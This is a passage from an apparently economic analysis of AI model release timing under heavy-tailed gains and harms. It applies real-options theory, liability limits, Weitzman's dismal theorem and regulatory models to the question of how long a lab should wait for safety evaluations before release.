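The waiting rule still holds under heavy-tailed gains if the expected gain is finite, but the multiple changes. For a model that rivals will supersede within months, it changes by only a few percent unless the tail index is very close to 1. At an index of 1 or below, the expected gain is infinite and no release threshold exists. The rule for a pending safety evaluation does not assume a lognormal distribution, because it uses only average gains and losses.

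### Adding jumps to the path

Merton (1976) addressed this problem for share prices in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*. He separated two kinds of news. Ordinary news arrives all the time and moves the price slightly, so the price follows geometric Brownian motion (GBM) most of the time. Important news arrives occasionally, at random moments, and can cause a large jump in the price.

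Merton assumed that jump sizes are bounded, which rules out a power law. He also rejected an earlier, heavier-tailed model of share prices, partly because it implied that every share has an infinite expected return.

Kou (2002) chose a more convenient distribution for the jumps in a model meant to match returns with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. The logarithm of each jump is exponentially distributed, so an upward jump itself follows a power law with tail index ζ.

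Both models are Lévy processes, which means that changes over separate periods of equal length are independent and have the same distribution.

### The threshold as an average peak

Mordecki (2002), in *Optimal stopping and perpetual options for Lévy processes*, found a threshold that works for the whole family. Imagine a clock that rings at a random moment, at a constant yearly rate equal to the discount rate. Let M be the highest log gain that V reaches before the clock rings. If V starts at $100 million and peaks at $250 million, M is ln 2.5. The release threshold is

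V* = I·E[e^M]

The threshold multiple is therefore the average ratio of V's peak to its starting value. The clock replaces discounting because the chance that it has not rung after T years equals the discount factor, e^(−ρT). Supersession raises the clock's rate from ρ to ρ + λ.

Under GBM, the chance that V rises by a factor of x before the clock rings is x^(−β), with the same β as in the earlier quadratic. M then has an exponential distribution with rate β, and

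E[e^M] = ∫₀^∞ e^m·βe^(−βm) dm = β/(β−1)

McDonald and Siegel's multiple equals V's average peak before the clock stops, divided by V's starting value. With a 10 percent discount rate, 40 percent volatility, no expected growth and no supersession, the clock runs for ten years on average and the multiple is 2.38.

The theorem also gives the value of the right to wait:

E[max(Ve^M − V*, 0)]/E[e^M]

For the $110 million model, this is $36 million, as before. The numerator is positive only if V's peak exceeds the threshold, in which case the lab releases before the clock rings.

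Mordecki and Salminen note in *Optimal stopping of Hunt and Lévy processes* that Darling, Liggett and Taylor had already solved the same problem in 1972 for paths that move in separate steps. The rule therefore also suits a lab that reviews its release decision weekly.

### Why only record lows raise the threshold

Boyarchenko (2004), in *Irreversible Decisions and Record-Setting News Principles*, extended real-options theory to prices with fat or lopsided tails. She stated the rules for when to act in terms of record high or low prices. The rule for investing uses record lows.

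Suppose a released model would earn $10 million in its first month, then $8 million, $15 million and $9 million. Its lowest monthly income so far would be $10 million in the first month and $8 million in each of the other three. Under the record-setting rule, a lab releases the model when the expected present value of this lowest-so-far series, over all the paths that income might take, covers the release cost.

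This applies Bernanke's bad news principle to a whole path of income. The fall from $15 million to $9 million is bad news when it happens, but it doesn't count because income has already been below $9 million.

*Universal bad news principle and pricing of options on dividend-paying assets* (Boyarchenko and Levendorskiĭ) proves the rule for any income that never falls when the underlying random factor rises. The rule therefore covers a model whose sales level off once most potential customers have bought it, even if demand has a power-law tail.

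Mordecki's record highs and Boyarchenko's record lows give the same threshold. For any Lévy process with expected growth α below ρ + λ, the average peak and the average trough, each as a multiple of the starting value, are linked:

average peak × average trough = (ρ+λ)/(ρ+λ−α)

With no expected growth, the right side is 1, so the threshold multiple is 1 divided by the average trough, meaning V's average lowest point before the clock rings as a fraction of its starting value. In the GBM example this fraction is 42 percent, so the threshold is $238 million, 42 percent of which equals the $100 million cost. The lab should release once V is high enough that its average trough covers the cost.

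The same two economists say in *A discrete time model of investment under non-Gaussian shocks* that the standard theory leaves the meaning of the factor β/(β−1) unclear. In their model of a competitive firm adding capacity, the factor is the expected present value of revenue calculated with the actual price, divided by the same value calculated with the lowest price so far.

### The same volatility with heavier tails

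To see how much the tail matters, we can keep volatility at 40 percent (a yearly variance of 0.16 in the logarithm of V) and change only its source. In the comparison below, half of that variance comes from GBM and half from jumps. V still has no expected growth.

The root equation gains terms for the jumps:

0.04z(z−1) − νz/(ζ−1) + νz/(ζ−z) = ρ + λ

Here ν is the number of jumps a year, which must be 0.04ζ² to give the right variance. The second term is a steady decline between jumps, which offsets their average gain. The equation has two positive roots, β₁ between 1 and ζ, and β₂ above ζ. Boyarchenko and Levendorskiĭ's formula for the average peak then gives

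threshold multiple = [β₁/(β₁−1)]·[β₂/(β₂−1)]·[(ζ−1)/ζ]

With ζ at 2 and supersession once a year on average, the roots are 1.785 and 8.740, and the multiple is 2.27 × 1.13 × 0.5, or 1.28. The other cases, all with a 10 percent discount rate, are:

| Source of the variance | No supersession | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBM only | 2.38 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Half from upward jumps, index 2 | 2.63 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
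| Half from upward jumps, index 1.2 | 4.04 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Half from upward jumps, index 1.05 | 9.89 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| Half from downward jumps, the mirror image of index 2 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.13 |

Without supersession, heavier upward tails raise the threshold a great deal because V declines faster between jumps. At an index of 2, a jump comes about once in six years and doubles V on average, so V must shrink by 16 percent a year between jumps to keep expected growth at zero. At an index of 1.2, a jump comes once in 17 years and multiplies V by six on average, and V must shrink by 29 percent a year. Over a long wait, the faster decline takes V to much lower troughs. The result is therefore consistent with Boyarchenko's principle, even though upward jumps cannot themselves create record lows.

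A short lead leaves little time for a jump, or for V to decline between jumps. With λ at 3, the chance of at least one jump before supersession is 5 percent at an index of 2 and 2 percent at 1.2. Without a jump, V would decline by about 5 and 9 percent respectively in four months. Moving half of the variance into upward jumps also halves the variance of the small movements, which are the only source of record lows besides this decline. At an index of 2, when λ is 1 or 3, the reduction in variance has a larger effect than the decline, so the threshold is slightly lower than under GBM.

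At λ = 3, an index of 1.05 still raises the threshold for a $100 million release from $117 million to $133 million. But that case requires V to shrink at 88 percent a year while the lab waits for a jump that comes once in 23 years.

Downward jumps lower the threshold for a different reason. A 90 percent fall counts as much in log variance as a tenfold rise, but in dollars a fall can't exceed V, while a rise has no limit.

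Upward jumps can raise the value of waiting without raising the release threshold. With λ at 1, the option to delay releasing a model worth $110 million is worth $14.8 million under GBM, $15.9 million with upward jumps of index 2, and $22.6 million with index 1.2. At index 2, the lab should release sooner than under GBM even though the option is worth more.

These comparisons assume that a decline between jumps cancels their average gain. Without that decline, jumps with an index of 2 add 16 percent a year to expected growth. That exceeds the 10 percent discount rate, so a lab with no risk of supersession would never release. With λ at 3, the multiple is 1.18, compared with 1.21 for GBM with the same expected growth. Most of the apparent effect of the tail then comes from growth, which a lab has to estimate anyway.

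### When the expected gain is infinite

Mordecki's formula, like McDonald and Siegel's, requires expected growth to be below the clock's rate. *A note on “Optimal stopping and perpetual options for Lévy processes”* (Mordecki, 2004) describes what happens when it isn't.

If growth equals the discount rate, there is no best time to release. For the $110 million model with both rates at 10 percent, the option is worth the full $110 million. The lab can get within 1 percent of that by waiting 45 years, because a cost paid that late has almost no present value.

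If growth is above the discount rate, the lab can reach any expected gain by waiting long enough. With growth at 20 percent, the present value of the expected gain would take 23 years to reach $1 billion.

If the tail index is 1 or lower, the expected gain is infinite after any wait, however short. Supersession solves the other two problems by raising the clock's rate, but it doesn't solve this one, because even a 1 percent chance of an infinite expected gain has an infinite expected value.

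The advice to keep waiting also depends on inconsistent assumptions. V already includes all of a model's expected future income, so if that income had an infinite average, V would be infinite today and the lab would have no finite number to compare with a threshold.

Real gains have a ceiling, because no model can earn more than its customers can pay. A ceiling makes the average finite, but the answer may then depend mainly on where the lab puts it. For a jump that at least keeps V at its current level, the average multiples are:

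| Tail index | Gains limited to 1,000 times | Gains limited to 1 million times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 | Infinite |
| 0.6 | 38 | 626 | Infinite |

The ceiling makes no practical difference at an index of 2, but it determines almost the whole average at 0.6, the lowest of Silverberg and Verspagen's estimates for patent returns. A lab that believed in such a tail could justify almost any threshold by choosing a suitable ceiling, so its calculation would be little use.

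An infinite variance is much less serious. At an index of 2, V already has infinite variance, though its logarithm does not, and the threshold without supersession is only a tenth higher than under GBM.

### What volatility leaves out

Every row in the table of threshold multiples has a volatility of 40 percent, yet the multiples without supersession range from 2.05 to 9.89. A lab therefore cannot calculate its threshold from volatility alone.

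The lab may not know σ either. With jumps of index 2, a lab that watches V for a year has an 85 percent chance of seeing no jump. If it sees none, it would measure volatility at 28 percent and growth at minus 16 percent. From those figures, the GBM formula gives a multiple of 1.22 without supersession, less than half the correct 2.63. With supersession at λ = 3, the error is much smaller, because the formula gives 1.09 and the correct multiple is 1.15.

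Merton described a similar trap for investors who sell options and hedge them with shares. In quiet periods they appear to earn easy profits, and then a jump causes a large loss. He pointed out that no finite variance they could have used in the standard formula would have protected them. He also showed that no combination of a share and its option removes the risk of a jump. That makes it harder for a lab to infer a discount rate from traded assets.

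Jumps can also carry V past the threshold. In this model, a jump of index 2 that crosses it takes V to twice the threshold on average. This doesn't hurt the lab, which releases a more valuable model than it planned to. But the derivation of the threshold as a price markup no longer works as it stands, because it assumes the gain on release is exactly V* − I.

Plans with several stages are more exposed to sudden jumps in V. In the earlier example of staged release with λ at 3, the lab should make a limited release when V is between $59 million and $132 million. If good news raises V from $50 million to $150 million overnight, the lab should skip the limited release, and it never gets the lessons early partners would have provided.

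### An options model of artificial general intelligence

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, model a firm or government that spends a constant amount each year on research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must decide when to launch. The profit it could earn by launching changes only in jumps. Breakthroughs, such as the 2006 advances in deep learning, raise that profit, and backlashes lower it. In one backlash, Britain's Lighthill report concluded in 1973 that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised, and investment fell.

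The firm launches when potential profit reaches a threshold proportional to β/(β−1) and to its total research spending so far. After launch, actual profits follow a second jump process.

Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI may take too long and cost too much for most private firms, leaving it to governments and a few very large companies. They think this could help avoid a dangerous race, because a small number of developers can coordinate more easily. Governments could also threaten a developer's future profits to make it wait until its system was good enough. But the paper contains no estimates of costs, jump sizes or jump rates, so its equations do not show how many firms could afford the research.

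Three problems limit what a lab with a finished model can take from the threshold.

The cost in the formula is mostly money that the lab has already spent. Under the formula, a lab that spent $2 billion on training would need twice the potential profit before launching as one that spent $1 billion, even if their finished models were identical. Only research spending that continues during the wait should count, and it is a reason to launch sooner.

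Gries and Naudé also use the smooth-pasting condition of equal slopes, which isn't always valid with jumps. Alili and Kyprianou, studying the right to sell an asset, set out when it fails for Lévy processes. It fails here because potential profit can pass the threshold only by jumping over it. If upward jumps follow a power law with index ζ and the cost is fixed, then by Mordecki's theorem the correct multiple is Gries and Naudé's β/(β−1) times (ζ−1)/ζ, which is half of theirs when ζ is 2.

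The remaining problem is a sign error in Gries and Naudé's conditions for more frequent or larger jumps to bring the launch forward. In their formula, the expected time to launch always rises with the threshold, but when they differentiate it, a plus sign becomes a minus, so their conditions rely on the firm reaching a higher threshold sooner. The effect of jumps on the launch date is still ambiguous, as they say, because more frequent breakthroughs raise potential profit faster but may also raise the threshold.

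Their distinction between jumps before and after launch is still useful. Before launch, a lab can respond to a jump by releasing or by continuing to wait. After launch, it can't respond unless it can withdraw the model, so only the jumps' average effect matters. A lab that expects customers to discover valuable new uses after release should include the average gain in V today. This can justify an earlier launch, and Gries and Naudé note that the launched system might be an imperfect prototype that still carries safety risks.

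### Why the evaluation rule needs only averages

In the rule for a perfect safety test, (1−p)L > pG(1 − e^(−kT)), G is the average gain from a safe release and L is the average loss from an unsafe one. The rule does not depend on σ or on how gains and losses are distributed around those averages. The version with false passes and false alarms also uses only averages.

In the earlier example, G was $100 million and the longest worthwhile wait was 101 days with λ at 1. If the gain from a safe model instead follows a power law with index 1.2 and the same average, the smallest possible gain is $16.7 million, half of all safe models earn less than $30 million, and only about one in nine earns more than the average. The limit is still 101 days, because the lab would release every safe model either way.

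This would change if some safe models were not worth releasing and the lab could find out which ones by waiting. The chance to avoid those models would be another reason to wait, and the value of that chance would depend on the whole distribution. A jump in demand during the evaluation is less of a concern. With jumps of index 2, the probability of a jump within 30 days is 1.3 percent, and a lab that waits can still benefit from it if the model passes.

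An infinite average gain breaks this rule too. If G were infinite and L finite, any delay would lose an infinite amount, so the longest worthwhile wait would be zero. Under Mordecki's theorem, the same kind of tail means that a lab should never stop waiting. The two answers conflict because in the evaluation rule the infinite gain is available today and shrinks with delay, while in the theorem today's value is finite and the infinite gain is still to come.

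Even with a finite average, a heavy tail makes G hard to estimate from experience. At an index of 1.2, the best 1 percent of releases contribute 46 percent of the average gain. A lab with 20 past releases has an 82 percent chance of never having had such a release. Leaving these releases out would lower its estimate of G from $100 million to about $54 million and raise its limit from 101 days to 221, so it would be willing to wait more than twice as long as it should. Rare losses have the opposite effect, because a lab that has never released a disastrous model will tend to underestimate L and wait too little.

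## Whose losses count, and what if the worst are enormous?

Because a lab cannot lose more than it owns, it will wait less than society would want for a safety result when rare disasters make up much of the expected harm from an unsafe model. A release can also benefit people outside the lab, and counting those benefits shortens the wait that is best for society.

### When the lab cannot pay

Under geometric Brownian motion (GBM), V never falls below zero, so a lab that pays $100 million to release a model can lose at most $100 million. The rule for a pending evaluation allows for a larger loss, L, but the earlier examples counted only the lab's share of it.

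Suppose instead that the harm from an unsafe release follows a power law with a tail index, ζ, of 1.1. In this invented example, the smallest possible harm is $100 million, and courts make the lab pay for all the harm until its assets of $50 billion run out. If $100 million is one unit, the lab's assets, A, are 500 units. The average harm is ζ/(ζ−1), or 11 units. The lab's own average loss is

1 + (1 − A^(1−ζ))/(ζ−1)

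which is about 5.6 units. Society therefore expects to lose $1.1 billion from an unsafe release, and the lab expects to lose $563 million. The harm exceeds the lab's assets in only about one unsafe release in 930, but the unpaid part of those few disasters makes up almost half of society's expected loss.

Both figures can replace L in the earlier rule for a perfect test. The table keeps the earlier 95 percent chance that the model is safe and $100 million gain from a safe release, with a supersession rate (λ) of 3:

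| Tail index of harm | Lab's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Longest wait for the lab | Longest wait for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | $200 million | 13 days | 13 days |
| 1.5 | $291 million | $300 million | 20 days | 20 days |
| 1.1 | $563 million | $1.1 billion | 41 days | 102 days |
| 1 | $721 million | Infinite | 56 days | No limit |
| 0.6 | $2.9 billion | Infinite | No limit | No limit |

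The lab's limited assets make almost no difference at an index of 1.5 or higher. At 1.1, society should be willing to wait about two and a half times as long as the lab, or 287 days compared with 117 when λ is 1. At 0.6, even the lab would lose money on average by releasing the model untested.

A poorer lab has less reason to wait. If its assets are $500 million instead of $50 billion, and the index is 1.1, its expected loss is $249 million and its limit is 17 days. Limited assets also weaken any penalty that a lab pays only after a disaster, including Tan's.

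An unreliable test shortens both waits. With 40 percent false passes and 5 percent false alarms, the longest justified wait at a tail index of 1.1 is 20 days for the lab and 63 for society. At an index of 1 or below, society should not release even a model that has passed, because even a small chance of a false pass makes the expected loss infinite.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that expected losses can become infinite when people must estimate the risk of disaster from limited experience. His model compares the present with a future about two centuries away, when consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is C times today's.

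He asked how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in that future. If we ignore impatience, they would give up the average of C^(−r), where C is future consumption relative to today's and r measures aversion to risk. If r is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level.

If the logarithm of C is normal, with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this average is finite:

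e^(−rμ + r²s²/2)

But people have to estimate s from a finite number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. The probability of a large fall in the logarithm of C then declines only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with it. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, however many observations people have. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

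The lab's example has a similar problem. If the tail index of harm were equally likely to be 1.1 or 2, society's expected loss would be 6.5 units. But if there were even a 1 percent chance that the index was 1 or lower, the expected loss would be infinite. A lab that has never caused a disaster has little evidence to rule out an index that low.

Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change, so he kept the amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on the value society places on its own survival. The amount depends heavily on that minimum. In his example, r is 2, the minimum is about a thousandth of today's consumption, and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent. Society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. If the minimum is about a hundredth of today's consumption, the same calculation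 gives 33 percent.

### How heavy are the tails of real disasters?

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that a heavy tail produces an infinite expected loss only if it is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. He also questioned Weitzman's estimates of extreme warming, which averaged the upper limits of 22 studies as if they all used the same data.

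Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how heavy the tail of economic disasters is. Output fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1 percent of cases. The tail index was about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He reasoned that with an index of 3, the dismal theorem would hold only if risk aversion, r, were at least 4, which he considered higher than normal.

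The evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests, because he confuses two exponents in his draft. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density of consumption near zero, but he inserts the tail index, which is one higher. With the correct exponent, the theorem requires only that r be at least as large as the tail index. For the deepest falls, an r of 2.4 would be enough. Economists usually put r between 1.5 and 4, according to Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010).

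But the estimate of 2.4 is very uncertain. It has a standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus says is too low because his ten-year periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National output also may not be a good guide to the harm an AI model could do.

Pindyck objected to a different part of the theorem. He argued that an extra unit of consumption may be extremely valuable to people close to starvation, but its value cannot be infinite. If that value has a limit, the expected benefit of preventing a disaster is finite even with a power-law tail.

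He also showed that a thinner tail can then justify more caution. He compared an exponential and a power-law distribution of global warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If r is 2 and the value of extra consumption stops rising at 5°C of warming, the average value is 10.4 under the exponential and 7.9 under the power law. The exponential makes moderate warming more likely, with a 22 percent chance of at least 3°C compared with 16 percent. If the value stops rising at 15°C instead, the power law gives the higher average, 17 compared with 13.

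The same reasoning applies to a lab, because its assets limit its losses. A lab with few assets should pay more attention to the chance of a moderately harmful release than to the exact shape of the extreme tail. A regulator acting for society has much more reason to study that tail.

### Does the theorem help with a delay of weeks?

If an unsafe release has an infinite expected loss, a test that catches even a few unsafe models is worth waiting for, whether it takes six weeks or sixty years. But waiting might also raise the chance that a careless rival causes a similar disaster. Releasing and waiting would then both have infinite expected losses, and comparing them would be meaningless.

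Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policy choice. A lab needs to know how much a delay would change the chance or size of a disaster, which the theorem doesn't estimate. Weitzman acknowledged that his two-period model leaves out the option value of waiting and learning.

A limit on total harm makes the evaluation rule usable again. If harm has a tail index of 1 and cannot exceed $1 trillion, society's longest worthwhile wait in the example is 91 days with λ at 3. If the limit is $100 trillion, it is 178 days. A 120-day wait is worthwhile only under the higher limit, so society would have to choose a limit before deciding whether to wait that long. A perfect test that takes 30 days is worth waiting for under either limit.

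### Learning before adoption

How long society should wait also depends on whether it can learn about the harm without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn this way. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely, so more sectors should adopt the new technology.

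In their numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and the damage in each is between one and five times that sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

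Faster progress lengthens the wait because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. It also makes the distant future count for more, so losing a few early years of benefits matters less. But if the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the new technology produces there, faster progress should speed up adoption.

Part of the delay arises because the two technologies in the example start out equally productive, so no sector would gain by switching immediately, even without any risk. According to the paper's formula, the first sectors should adopt after about 18 years with slower progress and 9 years with faster progress. With faster progress, adoption therefore starts earlier but finishes later.

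The example also gives little support for waiting a few weeks. After a month without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls only from 20 percent to 19.9 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, since a use that is very harmful to society may be profitable for the firm. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. A regulator could correct this with a different tax for each sector, or partly correct it by banning the most dangerous uses until the technology has a longer safety record.

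### Learning through adoption

Some harms appear only when many people use a model. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that this generally favors faster adoption, because regulators can then discover harms and respond to them sooner. The summary by the journal Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

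Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that the speed of learning does not depend on adoption, and they accept that early use in a few sectors might be a valuable experiment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms can be found before release. An evaluation can test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and discovering that harm through public use could be catastrophic. But no short test can reveal harms that develop slowly, such as the erosion of users' judgment.

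A limited release is a compromise between the two approaches. For the earlier example of a 30-day trial with partners, the expected values with λ at 3 and a tail index of 1.1 are:

| Decision | Value to the lab | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | $67 million | $40 million |
| Trial with partners, then full release if no problem appears | $64 million | $56 million |

The lab would skip the trial, although society would gain $16 million from it. These figures leave out anything the partners pay, so a lab that could charge them at least $3 million might run the trial voluntarily.

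### Why full liability may not be enough

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that making the developer pay for all the harm it causes removes this conflict only if the developer and society agree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects to pay less than society expects to lose, so it releases models that society would hold back.

Suppose the lab in the example has enough money to pay for any disaster. If it agrees that its model has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, its longest worthwhile wait for a perfect test is 102 days, the same as society's. That limit falls to 14 days if the lab believes the chance is only 1 percent. A lab that accepts the 5 percent estimate but has only $50 billion has a limit of 41 days, so excessive optimism can shorten the wait more than limited assets do.

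A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the harm society expects. To get the right result, the charge would also have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. The developer would have an incentive to overstate its pessimism, because that would lower the charge.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator first either allow a full release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve the AI model or order its withdrawal. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society without the regulator having to know what the developer believes.

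That result depends on several favorable assumptions. One is that withdrawing a model ends its harm completely, which is not true if anyone can download the weights. Others are that the developer and the regulator see the same trial results and that there are no rival developers. The outcome is also judged by the regulator's beliefs, but a regulator that exaggerated the risk would hold back useful models, just as an overconfident developer would release dangerous ones.

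### What delay costs other people

Society's limits in the earlier table count everyone's losses from an unsafe model but only the lab's gains from a safe one. Customers also benefit from a safe model, or they would not pay for it. If they gained another $100 million from a safe release, society's longest worthwhile wait at a tail index of 1.1 would fall from 102 days to 40. That is almost exactly the lab's own limit, because the lab would be ignoring about half of the harm and about half of the benefit.

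Customers may lose less from a delay than this suggests, since they can use another company's model. If a rival wins sales the lab would have made, the lab loses income but society may lose very little. A regulator should therefore count only the extra benefit the delayed model would have brought over the available alternatives.

Liability can also discourage innovation. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. A rule that made labs wait for safety results could similarly discourage them from developing some useful models at all.

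The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much stronger case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would benefit people alive today. Everyone now alive will eventually die without it, but it might make very long lives possible. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase expected lifespan as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent (1 minus 40/1,400).

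That comparison is between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 5 percent of its current level each year. With the same life expectancies, the best time to launch is after about 9 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still 32 percent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the deaths in the meantime would outweigh that benefit.

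Critics object that this reasoning treats a 32 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 32 percent of people. The second would be horrific, but the survivors could still have descendants. Another objection is that if the calculation counts only people alive at the time, it might recommend the same delay whenever it is repeated, and the launch would never come. That doesn't happen in this example, because the risk keeps falling and the rule is to launch when it reaches 32 percent.

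Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year. With the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is after about 64 years, when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 1.9 percent.

The two views differ much less about a delay of weeks. If only people alive today count, a one-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If the aim is humanity's survival, a reduction of about 0.008 points is enough. A one-month evaluation that halved a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would easily meet both standards.
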